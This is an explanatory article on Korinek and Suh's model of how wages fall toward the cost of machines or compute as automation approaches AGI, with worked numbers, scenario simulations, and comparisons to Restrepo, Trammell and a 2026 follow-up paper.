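# Korinek and Suh's model of wages capped by the cost of compute

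## How the model ties wages to the cost of machines

In March 2024 the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, which presents a mathematical model of output and wages as machines become able to do more and more of people's work. They asked whether wages would rise or collapse on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all tasks that humans can perform. Economists still use the model for comparison. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, lists it among the benchmarks for its most extreme scenario.

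In the model, wages can rise for a long time while automation is partial, and may rise forever if there is always enough work that machines can't do. But once machines can do every task, the wage falls to the return on capital, meaning what one unit of productive equipment earns for its owner per period. A worker then earns what it costs to have a machine do the same work. Wages can also fall earlier, while there are still tasks machines can't do, if automation advances faster than the supply of capital grows.

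Korinek and Suh state this result for capital in general, which includes factories and robots as well as compute (computing resources, measured in operations or chips). The phrase "compute cost of replicating labor" fits a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo better than it fits theirs.

### What sets a wage

In a competitive market, a firm keeps hiring as long as one more worker adds more to its output than the worker costs. Suppose an extra baker would add 30 loaves a day, and the going wage is worth 20 loaves. Every bakery in town would gain ten loaves by hiring, so they bid against one another until the wage equals what the last baker adds. Economists call that addition the marginal product of labor. Similarly, the return on capital, such as ovens, settles at what one more unit of capital adds.

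A wage therefore depends as much on the worker's surroundings as on the worker. A baker adds much more output in a shop with idle ovens than in one with no oven. Average output per head doesn't determine the wage, because an economy can produce a great deal while an additional worker adds very little.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains the last few centuries by which input to production was scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce, and population grew until one more person added only enough output to live on. Then technology and capital grew much faster than the number of workers. Labor became the scarce input, and its average return rose about twentyfold. Korinek argues that AGI would end that scarcity because machines that can do whatever people do would serve as labor, and investment could increase their supply.

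Everyone who offers labor in the Korinek–Suh model finds work. Trouble for workers shows up as a lower wage and never as unemployment.

### Tasks ranked by the compute they need

Korinek and Suh model production as a set of tasks, whereas textbook models usually combine a single quantity of capital with a single quantity of labor. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) give the example of making a shirt, which involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport, and sales. People or capital can do each of these tasks. Automation means that capital becomes able to do a task that previously needed a person.

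*Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) traces models of this type back to Champernowne in 1961. *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) built one into a theory of growth. In the simple version in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones), one unit of labor produces one unit of any task that machines can't yet do, and one unit of capital produces one unit of any task that they can.

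Korinek and Suh add a ranking of tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the amount of compute a machine needs to perform the task. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking on two legs over uneven ground takes a great deal, even though it feels effortless. The ranking depends only on how difficult a task is for machines, which can differ greatly from how difficult it is for people. A computer performs a single arithmetic step in one operation, while a human brain likely uses the equivalent of billions.

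The automation index, I, is the complexity of the hardest task that machines can do at a given time. Machines and people can both do the tasks below it, but only people can do those above it. The automated share, Φ, is the fraction of all tasks below the index. Korinek and Suh assume the index grows at a steady exponential rate, much like Moore's law (the observation that the performance of leading chips doubles about every two years). How quickly Φ rises then depends on how many tasks there are at each level of complexity, which varies across their timed scenarios.

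The tasks in the model never change, which seems odd given the history of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks changed, and they call the boost to labor demand from new tasks the reinstatement effect. Korinek and Suh accept that history but divide work into smaller tasks. "Teach theories of economics", which the occupational database O\*NET lists as one task for economists, breaks down into tasks such as recalling theories, planning a structure, preparing slides, interpreting students' questions and reading their faces. Korinek and Suh's example of a new job is prompt engineering, which consists of defining a desired output, writing a prompt, reading the response, judging it and deciding whether to try again. People did all of these things long before generative AI existed.

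So a new job, in this model, is a new bundle of old elementary tasks. This matters for the result. If machines can already do every element, they can do any new job that someone assembles from those elements, and inventing occupations offers workers no way out. (Whether human work really decomposes like this is one of the main points on which critics push back.)

### How tasks combine into output

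Within an automated task, capital and labor are perfect substitutes: k units of capital and ℓ units of labor together produce k + ℓ units of the task. Between tasks, substitution is hard. Korinek and Suh combine the amounts y(i) of all the tasks into total output Y with this formula:

$$Y = A\left[\int y(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,d\Phi(i)\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here A is the general level of productivity and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and Suh generally take σ to be below 1, so a shortage of one task limits how much the others can add to output.

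Their simulations use σ = 0.5, which makes output equal to A times the harmonic mean of the task amounts, a kind of average that stays close to the smallest values. If the economy performs half its tasks in amount 1 and half in amount 9, the ordinary average is 5 and the harmonic mean is 1.8. Aghion and colleagues call this a "weak link" production function. As long as people are the scarce input, the weak links are the tasks that only people can do, and those tasks are the source of high wages.

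### When labor stops being scarce

Suppose that all workers do human-only tasks and all capital does automated ones. Capital K spreads over a share Φ of the tasks, so each automated task gets K/Φ units. Labor L spreads over the rest, and each human-only task gets L/(1−Φ). Since every task enters the formula in the same way, an extra unit of input is worth most wherever the input is thinnest. The wage w and the return on capital R then stand in this ratio:

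$$\frac{w}{R} = \left(\frac{K/\Phi}{L/(1-\Phi)}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

The wage exceeds the return on capital as long as each automated task has more capital than each human-only task has labor, which means K/L > Φ/(1−Φ). Korinek and Suh call this region 1 and think it describes the past 200 years.

Automation works against the condition from both sides. Each newly automated task spreads the capital more thinly and packs the workers more densely into what remains. At some point the two amounts are equal. If automation goes further still, some workers would add more by doing automated tasks next to the machines than by crowding into the last human-only ones, and firms move them there. Every task then gets the same amount of input, K + L, and total output is simply

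$$Y = A(K + L)$$

In region 2 of Korinek and Suh's model, one more worker and one more unit of capital each add A to output, so the wage w and the return on capital R both equal A.

Some tasks may still need people at this stage, but that doesn't raise wages above the cost of machines. For example, with 4.6 units of capital per worker and 90% of tasks automated, each task gets 5.6 units of input per worker in the economy, so the remaining tenth of tasks occupies 0.1 × 5.6 = 56% of the workforce. The other 44% work in tasks that machines also do, where they are worth no more than the machines. All workers in the model are interchangeable, so these 44% could replace anyone in the tasks that machines can't do, and their wage becomes the wage for everybody.

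The border between the two regions depends only on K/L. The elasticity σ affects how far the wage rises above R, but not where that gap closes. Strong complementarity makes the last human tasks very valuable while few workers do them, because the rest of production depends on them, but it stops protecting workers once they are as plentiful per task as machines. Aghion and colleagues state the same inequality in a footnote, as a technical condition for automation to raise output at all. They mostly study economies that satisfy it, while much of what is new in Korinek and Suh's paper concerns economies that don't.

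### Why the return on capital is a replication cost

Korinek and Suh choose their units so that one unit of capital does as much as one worker in any automated task. Replacing a worker with a machine therefore costs R, the rent on one unit of capital, and an employer who can rent at that price won't pay a worker more. The wage can't stay below R either, because employers would then return machines and hire people until it rose again. Korinek describes this in plain language as labor and machines becoming "equally scarce".

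The one-to-one ratio is a normalization, not an estimate. If it took c units of capital to match one worker, the wage would settle at cR. Nakamura and Zeira's model uses this more general form. A machine for a given task requires some number of units of capital, and producers use it only if that number times R is no higher than the wage. Jones and Tonetti (2026) likewise give capital and labor separate productivities in each task. In US data, they find that capital's task-level productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labor's, so c has been falling. But a falling c need not lower the wage. If capital became twice as productive in every task, c would halve, but in a fully automated economy of this kind R would double, so cR would not change.

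The wage in region 2 is low relative to what workers earned while they were scarce, but it isn't fixed at any particular standard of living. If general productivity, A, doubles, w and R both double.

The baseline model also treats capital as uniform, so it can move instantly from one use to another. In an extension, Korinek and Suh suppose that a batch of tasks suddenly becomes open to automation and that only purpose-built compute can do them. At first there is too little compute to replace all the workers in those tasks. While the shortage lasts, people and compute are interchangeable at the margin, so the wage equals the return on compute, and both fall as firms install more. This is the only part of the paper where the price of compute in particular sets the wage. Once compute has replaced the last of these workers, the wage separates from the return on compute and begins to recover,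 while that return keeps falling until it matches the return on other capital.

### The hump in wages

With capital fixed, the wage first rises and then falls as automation increases from none to region 2. Two effects that Acemoglu and Restrepo had named earlier explain this. The productivity effect raises the wage because using plentiful capital for a task increases output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. The displacement effect lowers the wage because the workers who did that task move into the remaining ones, where each additional worker adds less to output.

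Early on, the productivity effect is larger. Each automated task has far more capital than each human-only task has labor, so automating another task brings a large gain, and the displaced workers have many other tasks to move to. Near the border of region 2, capital per automated task is barely higher than labor per human-only task, so the gain from automating one more task shrinks to zero, while displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn of the same combination in their own framework, where automation can reduce the demand for labor when machines are only marginally better than the workers they replace.

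Korinek and Suh's simulation values make it possible to put numbers on the hump. They set σ = 0.5, A = 0.5, L = 1 and an initial capital stock of K = 4.6. The arithmetic that follows is our own calculation from the paper's formulas, with capital held at 4.6 throughout. For these values the formulas for region 1 reduce to

$$Y = \frac{0.5}{\Phi^2/4.6 + (1-\Phi)^2}, \qquad w = \frac{Y^2(1-\Phi)^2}{0.5}$$

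With no automation (Φ = 0), output is 0.5/1 = 0.50 and the wage is 0.50²/0.5 = 0.50. Machines exist but cannot do any of the tasks, so workers receive all the output.

The simulations start at Φ = 0.608, where Φ²/4.6 is 0.080 and (1−Φ)² is 0.154, which add up to 0.234. Output is 0.5/0.234 = 2.14, and the wage is 2.14² × 0.154/0.5, or about 1.40. The labor share, the part of total income that goes to wages, is 1.40/2.14, about 66%. Korinek and Suh chose the starting values to match that share.

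Region 2 begins where Φ/(1−Φ) = 4.6, or Φ = 4.6/5.6 ≈ 0.82. From there on, output is 0.5 × 5.6 = 2.80 and the wage is back at 0.50.

| Automated share Φ | Output | Wage | Return on capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 96% |
| 0.58 (peak wage) | 1.99 | 1.42 | 0.13 | 71% |
| 0.608 (starting point) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 66% |
| 0.70 | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 46% |
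| 0.80 | 2.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 22% |
| 0.82 and above | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |

The wage is the same at the bottom of the table as at the top, even though output has grown 5.6-fold, so at the end none of the increase goes to workers. As more tasks are automated, the wage also falls much more steeply than it rose. At Φ = 0.30, automating one more percent of all tasks raises the wage by about 2%. At Φ = 0.80, it lowers the wage by about 9% and hardly changes output.

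The path of wages can be even more lopsided. Korinek and Suh plot a case with ten units of capital per worker and σ = 0.2, which makes tasks much harder to substitute for one another. Wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They then lose about 85% of their value as that share, Φ, goes from around 83% to 91%. Extrapolating from the first four-fifths of the path would not have predicted this fall.

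The table's starting point of 0.608 lies just past the peak, but this does not show that today's economy has passed it. Korinek and Suh chose the number to reproduce a labor share and did not count automated tasks in the world. The calculation also holds the capital stock fixed, whereas in reality automation raises the return on capital and so encourages investment.

More capital pushes the border of region 2 outward, but the amount needed rises steeply with the share of tasks machines can do. Keeping labor scarce takes more than 9 units of capital per worker when machines can do 90% of tasks, and more than 99 units when they can do 99%. When they can do every task (Φ = 1), the required ratio is infinite, so the wage equals A however much people have saved.

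## Four scenarios for wages on the way to full automation

The wage path in the table above assumes that capital is fixed. When the capital stock can grow, automation encourages investment, which makes labor scarcer again and raises the wage. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. They simulate four versions, which differ in how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks.

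### How far investment can hold wages up

Keeping wages steady takes more investment as automation advances. By the model's formulas, an economy that starts from the simulations' initial values and automates one more percentage point of tasks per year must invest about 2% of its output, beyond replacing worn-out machines, to keep the wage from falling. With the same capital but 80% of tasks already automated, it must invest about 10%.

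Korinek and Suh prove that the wage is always at least what it would be if the capital stock never grew, and at most what it would be if the capital stock jumped immediately to the most that a forward-looking household would ever want to hold (their Proposition 5). At that upper level of capital, the return just covers depreciation (10% a year in the simulations) and the household's impatience (4% a year).

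The wage starts at 1.40 and diverges widely between the two extreme scenarios. When machines can do 90% of tasks, it is 0.50 if capital has stayed at its starting level and about 13.7 if capital has fully adjusted, which takes 89 units of capital per worker. At 99%, the wage is still 0.50 with fixed capital but about 1,130 with fully adjusted capital, which takes about 8,900 units per worker. The wage rises this high because production with a very large stock of machines still depends on people for the last 1% of tasks.

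At 100% automation, both extremes equal A, or 0.50, because no amount of capital can keep labor scarce once machines can do everything. More saving can only postpone the wage's fall to that level.

### Whether human work has a most complex task

Whether an economy ever reaches full automation depends on how complex human work can be. In one version of the model, complexity has an upper limit. Korinek and Suh justify this limit by noting that the human brain has finite computing capacity, and they cite a 2020 report by Carlsmith on how much computing power would match it. Since the automation index grows exponentially, it passes the limit in a finite time, after which machines can do all human work.

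In the other version, task complexity has no upper limit. It follows a Pareto distribution, and each year machines take over the same percentage of the remaining tasks. The share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

Korinek and Suh don't choose between the bounded version and the one with an endless tail. The bounded version seems to fit their account of tasks better, because people already perform all of these tasks and human brains are finite. The endless tail is easier to defend on another reading they offer, in which some tasks stay human because society chooses not to automate them.

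People might also extend the tail by becoming more capable themselves. The blogger lydianottingham considers this idea in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, but objects that high human wages create a strong incentive to automate whatever people are paid to do. Korinek and Suh's model leaves this incentive out, because its automation index grows at the same rate whatever workers earn. If high wages sped up automation, an endless supply of harder tasks might not be enough to protect wages.

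### How fast automation can go before wages suffer

Even in the unbounded version, wages can collapse if automation is fast enough. Korinek and Suh's Proposition 7 gives the conditions, which depend on λg, the yearly percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks. Here g is the growth rate of the automation index, and λ measures how quickly tasks become rarer as complexity rises. Rapid technical progress and a thin tail of difficult tasks therefore both make the human-only share shrink faster.

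The other side of the race is how fast capital can grow. Once machines do nearly everything, a unit of capital earns about A, which is 0.5 per year in the simulations. Subtracting wear (δ = 0.10) and impatience (ρ = 0.04) leaves 0.36. Households also dislike consuming much less now than later, which limits how much they save. The parameter η = 2 captures this and halves the figure:

$$\frac{A-\rho-\delta}{\eta} = \frac{0.5-0.04-0.10}{2} = 0.18$$

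Capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. Labor stays scarce only while capital per worker exceeds Φ/(1−Φ), and when Φ is close to 1, that ratio rises about as fast as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. If that share shrinks by more than 18% a year, capital grows too slowly to keep labor scarce and the wage falls to A, even though some of these tasks always remain. A second threshold for the rate of shrinkage is (1−σ) × 18%, or 9%.

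| Yearly shrinkage of the human-only share (λg) | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| Above 18% | 18% | None; the wage falls to A |
| Between 9% and 18% | 18% | 2 × (18% − λg) |
| Below 9% | 2 × λg | 2 × λg |

In the middle range, wages rise while workers' share of total income falls. If the human-only share shrinks by 15% a year, wages grow by 6% a year and double about every 12 years. Output grows three times as fast as wages, so the labor share tends to zero. The proof in the paper's appendix gives the same result.

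Below 9%, capital is plentiful and growth is limited only by how quickly machines become able to use it, so faster automation raises wage growth. A share that shrinks by 18% a year halves in about four years, while one that shrinks by 1% a year takes about 70.

The thresholds depend heavily on the value of A. Setting A at 0.5 means that a machine in a nearly automated economy earns back half its cost every year. With A = 0.3 and everything else the same, the thresholds would be 8% and 4%, and a much slower wave of automation would lower wages.

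### The four simulations

Korinek and Suh call their first scenario "business as usual". Complexity is unbounded and the human-only share shrinks by 1% a year, a rate far below either threshold. Output grows by about 2% a year, similar to growth in advanced economies over the past century. Wages rise almost as fast, and the labor share falls slightly.

The baseline AGI scenario has bounded complexity and reaches full automation in 20 years. Machines take over the remaining 39% of tasks at a steady pace of about two percentage points a year. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before the 20 years end. Because the pace is steady, machines take over a growing share of the tasks that are left each year, from a tenth with ten years to go to half with two years to go. This rate eventually exceeds any possible growth in capital. After the collapse, the wage stays at 0.50, about 64% below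 where it started, while output growth settles at 18% a year.

In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. Investment delays the collapse only slightly, since the wage would reach its lowest point after 2.7 years even if the capital stock didn't grow at all. Machines take over nearly eight percentage points of tasks a year, so with 80% of tasks automated and capital still at its starting level, keeping wages steady would require investing almost 80% of output.

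The fourth scenario combines a burst of automation with an endless tail of tasks that machines don't take over. Korinek and Suh suggest that AI might quickly automate cognitive jobs, for example, while legal or cultural barriers keep other work human. Wages collapse much as in the five-year scenario. But investment continues, and around year 9 enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again. Wages then rise above A and keep growing. During the slump, no one could tell from wages alone whether a recovery was coming, because a worker earns A either way.

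The 5 and 20 years are assumptions. Korinek and Suh took them from the two ends of a range given by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away, "but without much confidence", as Korinek quotes him. Korinek later told Sablik (2025), in the interview *Anton Korinek*, that the leading AI companies were probably "not too wrong" about their public timelines. He still recommended planning for several scenarios because the technology is so uncertain.

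### Jobs that society reserves for people

Korinek and Suh also consider tasks that machines could do but that society keeps for people. They call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In the model, wages depend on the share of tasks that society allows machines to do, which can be lower than the share machines are capable of doing.

If society permanently reserves just 1% of tasks for human workers, labor becomes scarce again once capital exceeds 99 units per worker, and the wage can eventually climb to about 1,130, as calculated above. But investment then stops being profitable, and output stops growing unless general productivity rises. For automation to keep raising both wages and output, society would have to continue shrinking the reserve slowly.

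This result assumes that reserved tasks are like any others, in that the rest of the economy can't expand much without more of them. That might be true of judging, if a growing economy produces more disputes. It is less plausible for preaching, since manufacturing could probably grow a thousandfold without more of it.

The reserve might not last either. Korinek and Suh point out that if AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human judges, leaving court decisions to people could become hard to defend. People might also become unable to tell whether a robot or a human is serving them. Korinek's 2024 paper lists more reasons why human work may survive AGI. He expects some of them, such as distrust of machines and the time it takes to build and install them, to fade. Others, such as the wish for a human therapist or the appeal of watching human athletes, may last longer, but he thinks many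 of these will weaken too.

### Slowing automation to raise wages

A government could also slow automation down deliberately. Korinek and Suh find that the constant pace that maximizes long-run wage growth is the lower threshold, at which the human-only share shrinks by 9% a year and wages grow by 18% a year (Proposition 12). Automation at this pace is much faster than business as usual, so in the model automation can be too slow for workers as well as too fast.

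In the 20-year scenario, the policy changes almost nothing until year 14. From then on the government holds automation back, and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but grows until it is almost all of what the economy could have produced.

It isn't obvious that workers would want this trade. The model has a single representative household that owns all the capital and does all the work, so a fall in wages doesn't make it poorer. Low wages cause hardship when some people own little capital, and a government could then also redistribute capital or income directly. Korinek proposes taking "a small sliver" of the extra output and giving it to workers whose labor has lost value. In principle that could leave everybody better off, though he warns that it may be politically difficult.

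### When workers differ in skill

In an extension, Korinek and Suh drop the assumption that all workers are interchangeable and give each worker a limit on the complexity of the tasks they can do. Once the automation index passes that limit, the worker can do only tasks that machines also do, and earns the return on capital. Workers whose limit is above the index no longer face competition from those whose limit is below it.

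Wages can diverge sharply when some workers can do only automated tasks. In an economy with 4.6 units of capital per worker, where machines can do 90% of tasks, all workers earn 0.50 if they are alike. If 60% of them can do only automated tasks, the formulas give those workers about 0.46 and the other 40% about 0.96. The less skilled majority in effect add to the supply of machines, which makes the skilled minority's labor more valuable.

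As automation continues, the skilled group shrinks. If task complexity and the abilities of the most skilled people have no limit, this group earns ever higher wages while almost everyone else earns the return on capital. If skill does have a limit, the top group eventually loses its advantage too. Korinek and Suh add that wages fall most steeply for people who have invested most in their skills, because automation wipes out the value of that investment all at once.

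### A model that stops at 2030

In September 2026 Korinek returned to the subject in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written with the growth economist Charles Jones and three others. Their model stops well short of full automation. It follows the US economy only to 2030, mainly because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ about 62% of workers. They describe modest, substantial and extreme scenarios but attach no probabilities to them.

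In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of all the work in the economy by 2030, or about half of today's cognitive work. Output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and the labor share falls from 60% to 45%. The average wage ends almost 10% above its no-AI path, but cognitive wages end 11.5% below theirs, while wages in other occupations end 34% above. Electricians and care workers gain because AI doesn't do their tasks and the larger economy increases demand for their work. All workers in Korinek and Suh's model are in this position before wages start to fall, and capable robots could end the gains for electricians and care workers too.

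Unlike the 2024 model, this one includes unemployment. Cognitive wages adjust slowly and displaced workers struggle to change occupations, so 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed in the extreme scenario. Total labor income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher.

Here too, wages depend on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation. Korinek and his coauthors assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital leads to 3% more capital. They consider this fairly responsive, but think it reasonable because the capital is largely compute, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. In the substantial scenario, the average wage ends about 2% above its no-AI path. If the supply of capital adjusted fully, the gain would be about 5.5%. If supply were much less responsive, the average wage would fall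 below its no-AI path. In the extreme scenario, the paper's approximate formula implies that this happens when a 1% rise in the rental price leads to less than roughly 1% more capital.

All three scenarios start from limited use of AI. Korinek and his coauthors estimate that by mid-2026 AI was relevant to 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it about a tenth of the time on those tasks, or for 1.4% of all work. In the extreme scenario, that share reaches 30% three and a half years later.

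AI's capabilities have advanced much faster. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measured how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Neither figure estimates Φ, the automated share of tasks, because the index covers only work that people can do remotely and counts whole projects. An agent that does nine steps of a project well and ruins the tenth is likely to fail the project. The score can therefore stay low while the share of tasks AI can do is already high, and then rise quickly as the last obstacles disappear.

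## How low the cap could push wages

Full automation ties the wage to the cost of machines, but that cost could be high or low. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the wage ends at about a third of its starting level. Economists who accept the same mechanism have reached conclusions ranging from workers as a group earning at least as much as before AGI to workers being unable to live on their wages. Their conclusions differ mostly because they make different assumptions about what will stay scarce and compare the future with different points in the past.

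### A wage measured in compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, describes an economy with only two inputs, compute and human skill. AGI means that some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, and the supply of compute grows without limit. For physical work, a unit of compute also includes the energy and machinery needed. Once machines do all the work that growth depends on, the wage of a worker with skill s is

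$$W(s) = A \times \text{CEU}(s)$$

Here A is the output that one more unit of compute adds, which is also the price of that unit. CEU(s), the "compute-equivalent units" of the skill, is the compute needed to replicate whichever of the worker's possible tasks requires the most compute. Suppose a nurse can either update records, which would take a machine one unit of compute, or calm and examine a frightened child, which would take 100. The nurse is worth most with the child, because that frees 100 units of compute for other uses, so the wage is 100A.

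Some work may stay entirely human. Restrepo calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests crafts, hospitality and judging as examples. Firms leave such work to people only if people cost less than the compute needed to do it. A law that reserves jobs for people, by contrast, can push wages far above the cost of machines.

The labor share tends to zero because compute keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains perform roughly 10^26 to 10^28. The world's computers might eventually reach 10^54, but he puts their current capacity at 10^21, based on a 2023 estimate. That equals only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so even after years of rapid growth since then, the limit he describes is a long way off.

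A labor share near zero also doesn't imply low wages, since a tiny share of an enormous output can be a good income. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that the share will probably approach zero but takes no position on whether wages will rise.

### What an hour of work might cost in chips

The range of brain estimates alone makes the cap very uncertain. The table assumes a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, which are round numbers, not market quotes. It also shows the cap if the rent falls to a tenth of that, and if better software can do a person's work with a hundredth of the computation in the lower brain estimate.

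| Operations a second needed | Chips needed | Hourly cap at $2 per chip | Hourly cap at $0.20 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (efficient software) | 0.1 | $0.20 | $0.02 |
| 10^16 (low brain estimate) | 10 | $20 | $2 |
| 10^18 (high brain estimate) | 1,000 | $2,000 | $200 |

The figures for the cap range from two cents to $2,000 an hour, a 100,000-fold difference. The highest cap would hardly affect anyone, while the lowest would push wages down to almost nothing.

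This illustration is not a forecast, partly because AGI would change the rent on chips. If ten chips that rent for $20 an hour in total could do a job that pays $50 an hour, employers would compete for chips and bid up the rent. If there were only enough chips to replace a small part of the workforce, the rent would rise until replacing a worker cost about as much as the worker earned.

Korinek and Suh's extension with purpose-built compute works this way, and they suggest the rapid rise of large language models may be an example. If automation were slow and steady instead, investors would build the compute for each new task as it arrived. During a shortage, all new investment goes into compute, but the adjustment may still take a long time.

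In Restrepo's model, too, the value of compute falls as it becomes plentiful, but only to a positive limit. Once compute can do everything, doubling it roughly doubles output, so an extra unit always has some value. Philip Trammell, an economist who published *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* in February 2025, uses this point to argue that if a kilowatt-hour of electricity can do a day's work, it is worth a day's work to whoever buys it, and its price could rise accordingly. This counters the common intuition that nobody would hire a person if a robot could do the same job for a kilowatt-hour.

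### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo argues that AGI can't make workers as a group poorer, because they could always go on living as before. If a small but representative part of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and produced in the old way, its members would earn what they earned before AGI. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been adding to output, which in a competitive market equals their wages under AGI.

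If total wages were lower than before, this move would increase total output. But competitive markets already maximize output, so total wages must be at least as high as before. Workers with particular skills can still lose.

The argument also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. A zone that needs land or energy would have to outbid the AGI economy for it. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this weakness in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode on the paper. Benzell objects that a very powerful AI might use up the wood before people could get any. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails in this case, but replies that AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he adds, the sum of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. Tenants could still be worse off, however,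 because the gains might go to landowners.

### Why wages can still collapse

The two papers compare AGI with different earlier conditions, so Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages doesn't contradict the no-AGI zone. Restrepo's economy starts with no compute or other capital, so people initially work with their bare hands. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is also A when machines can do nothing, and it is A again when they can do everything. The 64% fall is measured from the peak between these extremes, when workers have plenty of machines to work with and the machines can't replace them.

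Today's workers are at that in-between stage. Wages fall similarly in Restrepo's own model when compute is plentiful and the software arrives late. Until the software arrives, a skill that machines can't replicate earns a premium because it is scarce. Once machines can do the last task that requires the skill, the premium disappears and the wage drops at once to the compute cost. If compute is the constraint instead, firms automate each task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, and total wages rise throughout.

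A no-AGI zone would not restore the wages of the in-between stage. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, each worker starts with 4.6 units of capital and produces 2.14, of which 1.40 is the wage. After full automation, a unit of capital would rent for 0.50, so workers in the zone would each have to pay 2.30 for the same 4.6 units, more than the 2.14 they would produce with them. Workers who each owned 4.6 units could run the zone, but they would earn more by renting out their capital for 2.30 and working outside the zone for a wage of 0.50.

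Trammell calls the calculation of a low final wage in this model "misguided", because there are many ways to make machines perfect substitutes for people while keeping "everything else the same", and they lead to different wages. He reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the one chosen.

Trammell's own example has two uses for capital: robots that replace workers, and equipment that both workers and robots use. If capital earns a third of income, his formula implies that people end up earning what they would with equipment worth half the price of a robot. Say a robot that matches one person costs $200,000. If workers previously had $50,000 of equipment each, their wages would rise by about 26%, because equipment would accumulate until each had $100,000. If they previously had $150,000 each, their wages would fall by about 13%. In this example, cheap robots lower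 wages only if they are cheap compared with other equipment.

### Being priced out of capital

Wages could fall much further if people and machines compete for the same capital. Another of Trammell's models has two ways of producing things, one with capital alone and one with both capital and labor. As the first becomes more productive, capital moves to it, leaving people with fewer tools.

For example, suppose a worker with k units of capital produces √k. At first each worker has one unit and produces 1, split equally between the worker and the capital's owner. Then someone invents machines that need no workers and earn 1 per unit of capital. Nobody will now lend capital to a worker for less than that, so workers cut back to a quarter of a unit each. They produce 0.5, pay 0.25 in rent and keep 0.25, half their old wage. If the machines become twice as productive, the wage halves again. Building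 more capital doesn't raise the wage, because all the added capital goes to the machines.

The total still grows, as Restrepo's argument would suggest. After the invention, income rises from 1 to 1.25 for a person who owns one unit of capital and falls from 0.5 to 0.25 for a person who owns none. A no-AGI zone would help the person without capital only if tools there were cheap, for instance because the group owned them or a law kept capital from leaving.

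Wages don't have to fall in this model. If the technology that helps people work also improves fast enough, it can offset the loss of tools, and wages may even rise. In their review of research on full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages may rise or fall, depending on the direction of technical change, the importance of natural resources, and whether doubling all inputs at least doubles output.

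### Automated research and fixed resources

In Korinek and Suh's baseline model, general productivity A never changes, so neither does the wage after full automation. They also consider what happens if machines do research and so raise A. Growth then accelerates until output becomes infinite in finite time, provided that

$$\frac{\Gamma}{(1-\Phi)(1-\theta)} > 1$$

Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do, Φ is the share of production tasks they can do, and θ measures how much existing knowledge speeds up new discoveries. If θ is zero, the two automated shares only need to add up to more than 100%. If discoveries get harder as knowledge grows, the threshold is higher, but enough automation of production can always exceed it. Since a worker never earns less than A, wages then rise without limit along with A, even as the labor share shrinks.

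Infinite output suggests that the model leaves something out. Output doesn't explode in Restrepo's version because he assumes that compute grows at a steady rate, while Korinek and Suh let a richer economy build capital ever faster. If compute grows by 20% a year and each doubling of technology makes further progress four times as hard, his formulas still imply that wages grow by 10% a year and output by 30%.

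Resources that investment can't increase work in the opposite direction. Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor, such as land or minerals, to production. Each additional machine then has less of it to work with, so the return on capital falls as machines accumulate. Households stop adding machines when the return only just covers depreciation (δ) and their impatience (ρ). The wage falls to the same level:

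$$w = R = \rho + \delta = 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14$$

The cap could push wages down to a tenth of the 1.40 that workers earn at the start of the baseline simulations. Wages fall this far even if some tasks always remain human, as long as the share of those tasks shrinks toward zero. In the business-as-usual scenario, wages otherwise rise forever, but adding a factor in fixed supply that receives 10% of income makes them peak after about 10 years, and labor is no longer scarce after 25 years.

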